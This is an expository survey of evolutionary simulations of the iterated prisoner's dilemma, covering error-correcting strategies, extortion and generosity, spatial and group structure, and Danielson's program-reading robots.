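CDDC keeps returning to cooperation against an unconditional defector, so it averages half a point per round while the defector averages 3. But if one of two cooperating CDDC players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, the first following its third letter and the other its second. Both then follow their fourth letter and return to cooperation. Two Tit for Tat players would keep retaliating in turn after the same accident. If CDDC accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, however, it follows its third letter and keeps defecting for the rest of the game.

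Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, calls this strategy Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", because a player repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. He reports that Pavlov frequently comes to dominate simulations that occasionally introduce a random new strategy, although individual runs take very different paths. Pavlov cannot spread among defectors until a tougher strategy, such as Tit for Tat, has displaced them. Once established, it is stable if 2R > T + P. With the standard payoffs, both sides equal 6, and a lone defector among Pavlov players would average 3 points per round, the same as they earn from one another. A small change in T, the temptation payoff, can therefore determine whether Pavlov is stable.

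### Lindgren's model with growing memory

Axelrod had fixed his strategies' memory at three rounds. In a 1991 paper, *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics*, the physicist Kristian Lindgren allowed memory to evolve too. Arthur, in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, describes the model as a tournament with a fixed number of players, in which every strategy meets every other, the successful ones replicate and the unsuccessful ones die. Mutations can alter a strategy's instructions or extend its memory so that it reacts to moves further back. According to *Coevolutionary Neural Population Models* (2018), which reused Lindgren's game, the game repeats indefinitely with the standard payoffs, and players make random mistakes in 1% of moves. Selection favors strategies with high average scores against those present at the time.

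A strategy can gain memory without changing how it plays. For example, CDDC can be rewritten as a sixteen-letter string covering two rounds, with each reply repeated for all four possible outcomes of the earlier round. The longer string plays exactly like the shorter one, so selection cannot act on the extra memory until a further mutation changes one of the repeated letters.

In Lindgren's simulations, the mix of strategies hardly changed for long periods, then a new strategy, often one with a longer memory, suddenly took over. It exploited a weakness in a strategy that had looked like the final outcome. What evolves in such a model therefore depends on how long the simulation runs, and also on luck. *Coevolutionary Neural Population Models* replaced the list of strategies with a neural network that represents the whole population, and found a wide variety of outcomes even when the strategies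 began in identical proportions.

Longer memory can help cooperators as well as exploiters. Lindgren's *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models* (1996) reports that one version of the model, which represented strategies as small machines, evolved a very robust cooperator that could correct errors. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) found that longer memory can promote cooperation in evolving populations, particularly when the game is very likely to continue.

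### Why niceness drifts

Hourigan and Eck (2004) tested whether evolution keeps the trait that Axelrod's successful entrants shared, never being the first to defect, in *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness"*. Their players were finite state machines with twenty states. Each state specified a move, the next state if the opponent cooperated, and the next state if the opponent defected. A hundred machines, initially random, played each other for 100 rounds per generation, and a machine's total score set its chance of reproducing.

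Cooperation evolved readily across a hundred trials. Mutual cooperation dipped during the first fifty generations, much as in Axelrod's ten runs, then climbed to about 450,000 of a possible 495,000 rounds per generation. In a run of 5,000 generations, however, the share of nice machines swung repeatedly between almost none and almost all. Cooperation can stay high even when few machines are nice, because a machine that defects once and then cooperates for 99 rounds is not nice but still cooperates nearly all the time.

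To see why niceness collapsed, Hourigan and Eck gave the machines what they called an IQ test, which awarded points for answering a defection with a defection. The test separated "smart cooperators", which passed, from "dumb cooperators", which failed. When everyone is nice, nobody defects, so the two kinds earn the same and selection favours neither. The ability to retaliate can then disappear by chance over many generations, leaving the population defenceless when a defector appears. Sigmund describes the same drift among Tit for Tat players.

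To remedy this, Hourigan and Eck turned 15% of the population into constant defectors in every generation. The defectors exploited the dumb cooperators and kept the ability to retaliate useful. In the run they plot, niceness settled near its maximum of 85% from about generation 1,685. In some other runs it never appeared, perhaps because the population contained nothing for selection to build on. When they linked twelve populations in a ring and let machines migrate between neighbours, niceness took hold in one population by generation 80 and in all twelve by generation 800. In a matching trial without migration, it emerged in only some of the populations.

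These are single runs of one model, so the particular numbers mean little, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Selection preserves a defence only while there are attackers, so a population can stay peaceful for a long time while becoming steadily easier to exploit.

### Training against a large field

Harper and colleagues trained the strategies that took eleven of the top sixteen places in Knight and colleagues' field of 272. Like Axelrod in his main experiment, they bred strategies against a fixed set of opponents, but they had a much larger set and far more computing power. By default, they ran a population of 40 for 500 generations and carried the ten best candidates over unchanged each time. The strategies that did well in tournaments were trained to maximize their average score against these opponents.

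They tried several ways of representing a strategy:

- A lookup table works like Axelrod's string. The best one lists a reply for every combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two. That makes 2⁶ = 64 entries, as many as Axelrod had, but a third of the memory goes to how the opponent opened.
- A finite state machine works like Hourigan and Eck's automata. Training left two of the sixteen states in one successful machine unused.
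- A small neural network takes in 17 facts about the game, such as the opponent's latest moves, each side's total defections and the round number, and turns them into a move. Five units in its middle layer were enough for it to perform well.

Some versions replace fixed replies with probabilities. Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top eleven places, and the lookup table came first with 2.955 points per round. All these representations did well, so the representation apparently mattered less than the training.

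These winners are nice, and they cooperate fully with one another. They also begin by cooperating with weaker opponents, but they retaliate quickly and exploit those that try a defection and cannot defend themselves afterwards. The simplest trained strategy, which finished tenth, shows how this can happen. It remembers one round, and its probabilities of cooperating, in the order used for CDDC, are 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12. It cooperates fully with an opponent that never defects and forgives a defection about half the time. But because of the zero, once it has defected against a cooperating player, it keeps defecting for as long as that player cooperates. An opponent that defects once and then returns to unconditional cooperation may therefore face defection for the rest of the match.

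The opponents explain much of why the same method produced first-move defectors in eleven of Axelrod's runs but nice strategies here. In a 200-round match, a player who opens with a defection against an opponent who never forgives can earn at most 5 + 199 = 204 points instead of 600, a loss of 396. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator throughout earns 1,000 instead of 600, a gain of 400. Opening with a defection to find exploitable opponents therefore needs roughly one unconditional cooperator for every unforgiving opponent to break even. Harper and colleagues likewise suggest that harsh retaliators in the training set may be why their method did not produce extortionate strategies.

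The training objective also affects which strategies evolve. The winning lookup table outscored its opponent in only about 48 of its 175 matches, while Always Defect did so in about 162 but ranked far from the top on points. When Harper and colleagues instead trained strategies to take over a small population, starting from a few copies, some of the results were "handshake" strategies. These open with a fixed sequence of moves that lets copies recognise one another, and they treat players that don't give the sequence as outsiders. A companion study, *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), is about these strategies.

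A designer can also reward cooperation directly. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Finocchiaro and Mathias made mutual cooperation an explicit objective of their genetic algorithm. This may be a sensible way to produce cooperative programs, but their cooperation is then not evidence that cooperating improves a player's own score.

### Random stress and a language model's descriptions

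Evolved strings are difficult to interpret, especially long ones. Yildirim (2025), in *Evolving Personalities in Chaos*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 to interpret them. The strategies have a conventional encoding, with two letters for the opening moves and sixteen for the possible histories of two rounds. Fifty strategies evolved for 100 generations, with points in the game as their fitness.

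The evolution's new feature is an environment in which random events interfere with play: an intended move flips (5% probability), all payoffs halve for a round (2%), the temptation payoff doubles from 5 to 10 (10%), a player's memory is wiped (5%), or a player sees the opponent's move in advance (5%). Yildirim concludes that such chaos selects for resilient and forgiving strategies, but the results give limited support for this. Cooperation in the stressed population fell for about 35 generations, partly recovered, and then declined again, while it stayed near 50% in the unstressed population. The champion that the paper examines in detail cooperates in only 4 of its 18 letters, and in a test against Tit for Tat it failed to recover from one accidental defection.

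A program put each champion through four short tests and passed the results to the language model, which returned a name, a motto, a description and a moral alignment of the kind used in role-playing games. The model named this champion "The Paranoid Pacifist", classed it as "Lawful Neutral" and attributed to it "a deep mistrust of lasting peace". A name that described it as a part-time exploiter would have fit at least as well. In the test on which the description was based, the champion played 50 rounds against an unconditional cooperator and defected in 25 of them. Its partner earned 75 points instead of the 150 that mutual cooperation would have given.

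The string contains only C's and D's, so the mistrust and the pacifism are the describer's interpretations. Axelrod also interpreted when he called one of his evolved replies accepting an apology, but he printed the exact history and reply next to the name, so readers can judge whether it fits. The label from Yildirim's fourth test does not match how the strategy works. Yildirim doubled the temptation payoff for several rounds against Tit for Tat, found that the champion's rate of defection fell by 12.1%, and classified it as "Principled". But the champion chooses its moves by looking up the last two rounds and has no access to payoffs, so it could not have detected the larger temptation or resisted it.

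## How noise, population structure and simulation design change what evolves

Yildirim's stressed environment combined five kinds of disturbance, so it is hard to separate their effects. Changing one condition at a time makes its effect clearer. The simplest condition to change is how reliably players carry out their moves, and a short calculation shows how this affects Tit for Tat.

### Tit for Tat with errors

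Suppose Alice and Bob both play Tit for Tat, and each move has a small probability ε of coming out as the opposite of what the player intended. Let a and b be the probabilities that Alice and Bob cooperated in the last round. Alice copies Bob, so she cooperates next if Bob cooperated and she makes no error, or if Bob defected and she makes one:

a(next) = (1 − ε)b + ε(1 − b).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

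a(next) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(b − ½),

and the same holds for Bob with a and b exchanged. Both probabilities start near 1 and drift towards ½. Alice's and Bob's moves in the same round are also independent. Her move copies his previous one, which copied her move before that, and so on back to the start. His move goes back through the other half of the moves, so no single error affects both. In the long run each of the four outcomes therefore has probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and each player averages

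(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

A lower error rate only delays the fall in expected score. With 1% errors, the expected score falls to about 2.38 by the hundredth round, and with 0.1% errors it takes about a thousand rounds to fall that far. In the noisy reruns of Axelrod's second tournament, Tit for Tat lost its lead at an error rate of just 1%.

### Two ways to recover from a mistake

Generous Tit for Tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability q. If q is too high, opponents can score more by defecting than by cooperating. An opponent who always defects scores 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q, which exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation if q is above ½. An opponent who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round if Generous Tit for Tat retaliates,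 so defecting once raises the opponent's expected score if 2 > 3(1 − q), or q > 1/3. The stricter limit is therefore 1/3. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak's *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* gives the general limit on q for a game that never ends as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

When q is close to 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliatory defections on average before the players return to cooperation. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (CDDC, described earlier) recovers after a single round of mutual defection, without randomness. The table lists the benefits and drawbacks of each remedy.

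| Strategy | Average against its own kind, 1% errors | Average against Always Defect, no errors | Always Defect's average against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous Tit for Tat (q = 1/3) | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |

Both remedies restore nearly all the points that Tit for Tat loses to errors, but both do worse than Tit for Tat against defectors, so it still has a role. According to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, simulated populations whose members react only to the other player's last move often go from Always Defect to Tit for Tat and then to Generous Tit for Tat. If players can also take their own last move into account, evolution often leads to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

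In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) wrote that the strategy succeeds because it recovers from mistakes and because it exploits unconditional cooperators, which keeps them from drifting into the population the way they do among Tit for Tat players.

However, with the standard payoffs, a lone defector among Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players does as well as they do if the game never ends. Any chance of the game ending puts the defector ahead, because it earns 5 points in the first round of each pair and 1 in the second. At w = 0.9, the defector expects 31.05 points and the others expect 30. For Win-Stay, Lose-Shift to outscore the defector, w has to exceed (T − R)/(R − P), which equals 1 here. If T were 4 instead of 5, w would only have to exceed ½.

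*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that cooperation also depends on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. Without errors, the same strategies with one-round memory can enforce cooperation in both games. With errors, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can be evolutionarily stable only when players move simultaneously. When they take turns, every strategy with one-round memory that sustains cooperation has to randomise after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable. As a result, players who took turns often cooperated less in simulations, though the difference was smaller than the stability analysis would suggest.

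### Why no strategy is safe from every invader

Axelrod had shown that no single newcomer can outscore Tit for Tat in a population of Tit for Tat players if w, the probability of another round, is at least 2/3. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum considered several newcomers at once. They proved that no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when future rounds matter enough, because some mixture of rare invaders can always displace it.

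Mutation can help Tit for Two Tats replace Tit for Tat, even though Tit for Two Tats is much easier to exploit. Suppose mutation keeps producing a few players of Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects on the first move and plays Tit for Tat afterwards. When Tit for Tat meets one of these players, they take turns defecting for the rest of the game. Tit for Two Tats doesn't retaliate against the first defection, so both players cooperate from then on. At w = 0.9, the expected score against the suspicious player is 23.7 points for Tit for Tat and 27 for Tit for Two Tats. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats score the same against each other and against their own kind, so Tit for Two Tats has the higher average score and spreads as long as the suspicious players keep appearing.

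García and van Veelen's *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* extends this to sequences of invaders. A neutral mutant, which scores exactly as well as the natives, can let a third strategy invade that could not have done so alone. For example, unconditional cooperators can drift into a Tit for Tat population. At w = 0.9, once they exceed 44% of the population, a defector scores more than the natives do. Cooperation can also invade a population of defectors this way. Suspicious Tit for Tat can drift in because it never cooperates first, and a strategy that opens with two cooperative moves can then start cooperation with it. Every equilibrium of the game can be invaded through some indirect route of this kind.

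To test the theory, they evolved finite state machines with no limit on the number of states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or redirect a transition. Populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the departures from an equilibrium in populations of more than 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. They conclude that smarter strategies would not end the cycles. The amount of cooperation over a whole cycle depends more on which mutations are likely.

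Errors can block some of these routes out of cooperation. Unconditional cooperators and Tit for Tat players behave identically only while nobody makes a mistake, so even a small error rate can create differences in payoff for selection to act on. Noise ruins cooperation between Tit for Tat players but can help to stabilise other cooperative strategies.

André makes a different objection in *Evolutionary parsimony*: real organisms are unlikely to produce exactly neutral mutants, so selection that depends on them is largely a theoretical artefact. He assumes instead that small mutations arise before large ones, so that a population always moves to the nearest strategy that does strictly better. Under this assumption, most of the game's equilibria are unreachable, including those that depend on arbitrary cues such as the round number. If he is right, biological populations will reach fewer outcomes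 than the proofs imply. Neutral mutants are common in simulations, however, because two different strings of C's and D's often play identically, as Hourigan and Eck's nice machines did.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that let one player set how the two players' scores are related, whatever the other player does. These are the zero-determinant strategies mentioned earlier, named after a determinant that equals zero in the derivation.

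Take a player who cooperates with probabilities 7/9, 0, 2/3 and 0, in the order used for CDDC. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in those four outcomes. Over a long game the player must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, so

(2/9)v₁ + v₂ = (2/3)v₃.

The player's average is A = 3v₁ + 5v₃ + v₄ and the opponent's is B = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + v₄. Since the four shares add up to 1,

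A − 2B + 1 = −2v₁ − 9v₂ + 6v₃,

which is zero by the first equation. Rearranged, A − 1 = 2(B − 1). The player always gets twice as much as its opponent above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. An opponent who wants more points can get them only by raising the extortioner's score twice as fast, and does best by cooperating in every round.

Generous versions fix the line at the other end. With probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4, the same algebra gives 3 − A = 2(3 − B), so when cooperation falters the generous player loses twice as much as its opponent. These are the long-run averages without errors:

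| Average score of | against extortionate | against generous | against Always Cooperate | against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortionate** | 1 | 2.33 | 3.5 | 1 |
| **Generous** | 1.67 | 3 | 3 | 0.78 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 2.25 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always Defect** | 1 | 1.89 | 5 | 1 |

The extortioner never scores less than its opponent, but two extortioners earn only 1 each. A generous player entering a population of extortioners earns 1.67 and does better than they do, while an extortioner entering a generous population earns 2.33 and does worse than the generous players, who earn 3. Beating each opponent helps only if the population is tiny. A single extortioner outscores one generous player, ties when there are two, and falls behind when there are three or more.

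The table also shows how extortion can lead to cooperation. An extortioner does as well as a defector among defectors, so it can drift into a population of them. Once extortioners are common, even an unconditional cooperator outscores them. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found that extortionate strategies help cooperation evolve in reasonably large populations but are not the long-run outcome. Extortion did particularly well when two separate populations evolved against each other, and it favoured the population that evolved more slowly.

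In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated populations of 100 that started with extortionate strategies and evolved generous ones. When they allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict. These strategies have to limit their generosity. In the simplified game with a benefit and a cost, and with weak selection, a population of N can resist every invader if the generous player's loss is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times its opponent's, or just under twice in a large population. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does not resist every invader, and Stewart and Plotkin identified a strategy that selection favours over it.

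Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak sort most of the well-known strategies into partners and rivals. A partner earns R with its own kind and never lets an opponent earn more than R. A rival never earns less than its opponent. Generous Tit for Tat is a partner, while Always Defect and the extortioners are rivals. In their simulations, partners did well when cooperation brought large benefits, populations were large, games were long and errors were rare. Small populations and short games favoured rivals, so a researcher can get either result by choosing the population size.

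In other experiments, people played against extortionate or generous programs but were not told what they were playing against. The extortionate program beat every person it played, but the generous one earned more on average, because people gave up points to avoid an unequal result. People who were told that their opponent was a computer program cooperated equally with both kinds.

### Playing with neighbours

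In the models so far, every player was equally likely to meet every other. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May instead put unconditional cooperators and defectors on a square grid. Each cell played one round with each of its eight neighbours and with itself, then copied whichever of these cells had scored highest. Nowak and May set R to 1 and both P and S to 0, and varied T.

On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator plays five cooperating neighbours and itself, earning 6 points, while the defector opposite plays three cooperators and earns 3T. Cooperation therefore advances along the border if T is below 2. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors plays five cooperators and earns 5T. The cooperators next to it can also see a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators, which earns 9 points, so they copy the defector only if T is above 1.8. When T is between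 1.8 and 2, cooperators advance along straight borders and defectors advance from corners. The pattern never settles, and roughly a third of the cells cooperate even though no player remembers anything or retaliates.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues give a more general rule in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. Their players sit on a network, and each cooperator gives up c for each neighbour, who gains b. When a randomly chosen player dies, its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Selection favours cooperation if b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours each player has. This is because a cooperator competing for the place has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector. The cooperator gains b from that extra neighbour but loses ck by helping its own k neighbours. With four neighbours, b must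 be more than four times c.

The rule is an approximation for weak selection and populations much larger than k, and it depends heavily on how players replace one another:

| How the population changes | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|
| A random player dies and its neighbours compete for the place | b/c > k |
| A random player keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour, in proportion to fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
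| A player reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | never |

In the third case the cooperator and the defector at the border compete directly. The cooperator's extra cooperating neighbour is then no advantage, because the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. The players' characters are the same in all three rows. The shape of the network can matter as much. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) reports that a star, in which one central player is linked to everyone else, helps cooperators no more than random mixing does, although its players have slightly fewer than two neighbours on average. The timing of updates is another choice. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth) reviews grids that update all players at once separately from grids that update one randomly chosen player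 at a time.

Space can also work against cooperation. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck, so the payoffs run T > R > S > P. If these are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a share x of a well-mixed population cooperates, a cooperator averages 1 + x and a defector averages 3x. The two are equal at x = ½, so half the population cooperates even without spatial structure. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that putting this game on a grid often lowers the share of cooperators. The best reply is to do the opposite of the other player, so cooperators do not gain from forming compact clusters as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who simulated only the prisoner's dilemma might wrongly conclude that spatial structure always promotes cooperation.

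### Favouring one's own colour

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod added visible groups to a grid simulation in 2006. Each agent had one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for neighbours of its own colour and one for other neighbours. Agents played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and those that scored well were more likely to place offspring in an adjacent empty cell. Colour had no effect on the payoffs, and agents could not remember past encounters.

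The two rules allow four types: agents that help everyone, nobody, only their own colour or only other colours. Without selection, each type would make up a quarter of the population. In the simulations, about three quarters of the agents came to help only their own colour. Offspring live near their parents and usually inherit both colour and rules, so a neighbour of the same colour is likely to be a relative that helps in return. These agents cooperate within their colour but refuse to help agents of other colours, even those that would have helped back.

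### Graded choices and ambiguous reciprocity

All these players either cooperate or defect, while people can usually help a little or a lot. In *Nature* in 2024, Efferson, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr examined whether reciprocity survives when players can choose how much to help. In their model, two players each receive an endowment of 1. The first transfers any part of it to the second, and the transfer doubles in value. The second then transfers any part of its own endowment to the first, and this also doubles. Each player ends with 2 if both give everything, and with 1 if neither gives anything.

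A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. In the main version, the rule is a straight line defined by two numbers, what the player gives after receiving nothing and what it gives after receiving everything. The values below illustrate the three important types of strategy.

| Type of reciprocity | Gives after receiving nothing | Gives after receiving everything | Two such players settle at | Each then earns |
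|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| De-escalating | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An ambiguous player gives more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one. In simulations with a simpler strategy space that excluded this type, cooperation evolved and lasted under a wide range of conditions. When ambiguous players were allowed, cooperation often appeared but never lasted. Escalating players spread first. Once everyone gives the maximum, it hardly matters how strongly a player would escalate, so that trait drifts, and some of its values allow ambiguous players to invade. De-escalating players soon displace them. Ambiguous reciprocity therefore destroys cooperation without ever becoming common, so its rarity in real life is no reason to leave it out of a model. Extending the game from 100 to 1,000 interactions or adding random mistakes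 in the size of transfers made almost no difference.

The researchers then tested competition between groups, a rival explanation of human cooperation. The population consisted of 40 groups of 24, and richer groups could displace poorer ones. With one-shot games, group competition produced cooperation only if migration was low, the richer group almost always won, and people migrated before playing rather than afterwards, when they would take their gains with them. Combining repeated games within groups with competition between groups produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition creates a cooperative state that is easily lost, and group competition helps sustain it. Small differences between groups were enough, at around 4–7% of the total variation in strategies.

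The combined model predicts large opening transfers and escalation within the group, and small opening transfers and de-escalation towards outsiders. The researchers tested this prediction among the Ngenika and Perepka, two horticultural peoples who live about 30 km apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea and have no remembered hostilities. Each participant received five kina, about half a good day's wage for informal labour, and played the game once with an anonymous partner whose group they knew. Second movers stated in advance how they would respond to each possible transfer. First movers gave more to members of their own group, and second movers escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other.

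Only the combined scenario regularly predicts this behaviour. That is good evidence against the other two as modelled, but weaker evidence about human history. In-group favouritism alone would not single out the combined scenario, since Hammond and Axelrod's agents evolved it without repeated games or battles between groups. The inference depends on the contrast between escalating and de-escalating replies, which the experiment measured in only two societies.

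### What a robustness check should vary

These results suggest which parts of a simulation to change before trusting the strategy that comes out of it.

- **Errors and timing.** Run the model with no errors and with several error rates, and let players take turns as well as move together.
- **The available strategies.** *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* recommends a set that is unbiased and whose members are computationally equivalent, so that the choice of strategies does not favour one outcome from the start. The set should also include strategies that nobody expects to win, such as ambiguous reciprocators.
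- **Mutation, memory and turnover.** Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that changing the mutation rate, the rate at which players are replaced or the role of memory can tip the same kind of population from cooperation to defection. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* examines a further choice, which strategies are likely to mutate into which others.
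- **Length of the run.** Axelrod's main runs lasted 50 generations and Lindgren's up to 90,000. A short run can end during a cooperative phase and make it look permanent.
- **Population and payoffs.** Vary the number of players, who meets whom, how they replace one another and the size of the temptation. A different social dilemma, such as the snowdrift game, is a harder test than new numbers in the same one.

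The effects of noise, population structure and simulation design can depend on one another, so varying them one at a time is not enough. Efferson and colleagues crossed three scenarios with six features of their model and simulated 50 independent populations for each of the 936 resulting combinations. Testing repeated games and group competition only separately would have suggested that neither could sustain much cooperation.

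## Danielson's virtuous robots

In the models described so far, players judged one another by past moves or, in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, by colour. Peter Danielson's robots instead read each other's programs before they played. His *Artificial Morality* (1992) put them into single-round games to test the philosopher David Gauthier's claim that people who care only about their own interests have good reason to become moral.

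### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer makes whichever move benefits it most at the time, which in a single prisoner's dilemma means defecting. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If people can tell the two apart, only constrained maximizers receive any cooperation, so they do better. Gauthier added that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when the act itself lowers one's payoff.

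People read each other imperfectly, so Gauthier worked with probabilities. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, uses the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 for the game, and they keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one with probability q. Everyone can count on at least the 1 point from mutual defection, except a constrained maximizer who has been fooled. The averages are

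constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 2rq.

The constrained maximizer does better when p/q > 1 + 1/r. Recognition has to be more than three times as likely as deception if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth is. When nobody can fool a constrained maximizer, q is zero, and any chance of recognition is enough.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined this calculation to allow for accidental exploitation and still found the argument defective. In Franssen's view, the argument may work only for one rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. That newcomer can treat r as fixed, but if everybody chooses a disposition at once, r depends on all their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty. Even if I can see that you intend to cooperate, why should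 I expect you to do so when you would gain by changing your mind?

Neither difficulty arises for robots. A program follows rules by construction, and it cannot depart from its code. Danielson therefore asked what kind of player a designer should build, which is easier to test than what a rational person should do once the game has begun.

### Programs that read each other

Danielson had worked on the repeated game too. Philipps relates that Danielson spent most of a weekend on a strategy that he was sure would defeat Tit for Tat, but it failed. Still, Danielson denied that Tit for Tat is moral. It gains more in later rounds than it gives up by cooperating, and he regarded all such reciprocity as a mechanism of selfishness. He thought the prisoner's dilemma could reveal something about morality only in a single encounter, with no prospect of future gain. There, a constrained maximizer that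 meets another earns 2 points when defecting would have earned it 3, and no later round makes up the difference.

Philipps accepts the approach but not the terminology. He considers reciprocity one of the biological roots of morality and would include it under "artificial morality", even though modern morality is no longer only reciprocity.

Players in a single game have no past or future rounds, so they need some other basis for treating some opponents differently from others. Danielson wrote the players in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and let each one examine the other's code. But if Alice's program runs Bob's to find out what it will do, and Bob's does the same with Alice's, each run starts another and neither program ever makes a move.

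Some pairs of rules have no clear outcome even without a loop. If Alice's rule is to do what Bob does and Bob's is to do the opposite of what Alice does, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If each player's rule is to copy the other, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy the rules. A successful program therefore has to score well and also reach a decision against many different opponents, including copies of itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson managed this with approximations of the rules he had in mind. These approximations still cannot play against every conceivable program.

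### Four players and their scores

Four of the players are enough to follow the argument between Danielson and Gauthier:

- The **unconditional cooperator** cooperates with everyone.
- The **conditional cooperator** is Danielson's version of the constrained maximizer. It cooperates with whoever will cooperate with it.
- The **reciprocal cooperator** is Danielson's own proposal. It cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own.
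- The **unconditional defector** defects against everyone.

Philipps compares the middle two to merchants. The conditional cooperator sells at a fair price to every customer who pays, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the customer bargains. Danielson thought Gauthier had left a gap here, because a rational player has no reason to give anything to people who will cooperate whatever happens to them.

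The table gives the score of the player on the left, on the assumption that two reciprocal cooperators manage to cooperate.

| Score of | against unconditional cooperator | against conditional cooperator | against reciprocal cooperator | against unconditional defector | Average in an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
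| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both discriminating players beat the defector, which supports Gauthier's main claim. Viminitz (1996), in *No Place to Hide*, sums up Danielson's amendment to that claim by saying that nice guys finish first, but not necessarily the nicest. In the equal mix, for example, the nicest player comes last.

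The reciprocal and conditional cooperators have identical scores except in the first column, where the reciprocal cooperator scores 3 against the unconditional cooperator instead of 2. Its lead in points therefore equals the unconditional cooperators' share of the population. It leads by a quarter of a point if they make up a quarter, and ties if there are none. The reciprocal cooperator is no better than the conditional cooperator at finding partners or resisting defectors.

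### The "moral monster"

Gauthier replied that Danielson had made a "moral monster". An unconditional cooperator gets nothing from this player, just as it gets nothing from a defector. The exploitation also leaves the two players with a combined 3 points, when mutual cooperation would have given them 4.

Philipps recounts that Danielson defended his reciprocal cooperator by asking what a society of each type of player would be like, rather than claiming only that it was more rational. Conditional cooperators support one another, but they also support naive players, who cooperate with everybody. Defectors live off the naive players, so conditional cooperators indirectly support defectors too. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both the naive players and the defectors. Philipps compares this to Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in the fields to deprive the foxes of food.

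The payoffs allow a rough check of this reply. Reciprocal cooperators do not directly reduce defectors' payoffs. Defectors average 1.5 in the equal mix, and they would still average 1.5 if more conditional cooperators replaced the reciprocal cooperators. Only the naive players' average would change, from 1 to 1.5. Reciprocal cooperators can therefore harm defectors only later, as the naive players whom defectors exploit become scarce.

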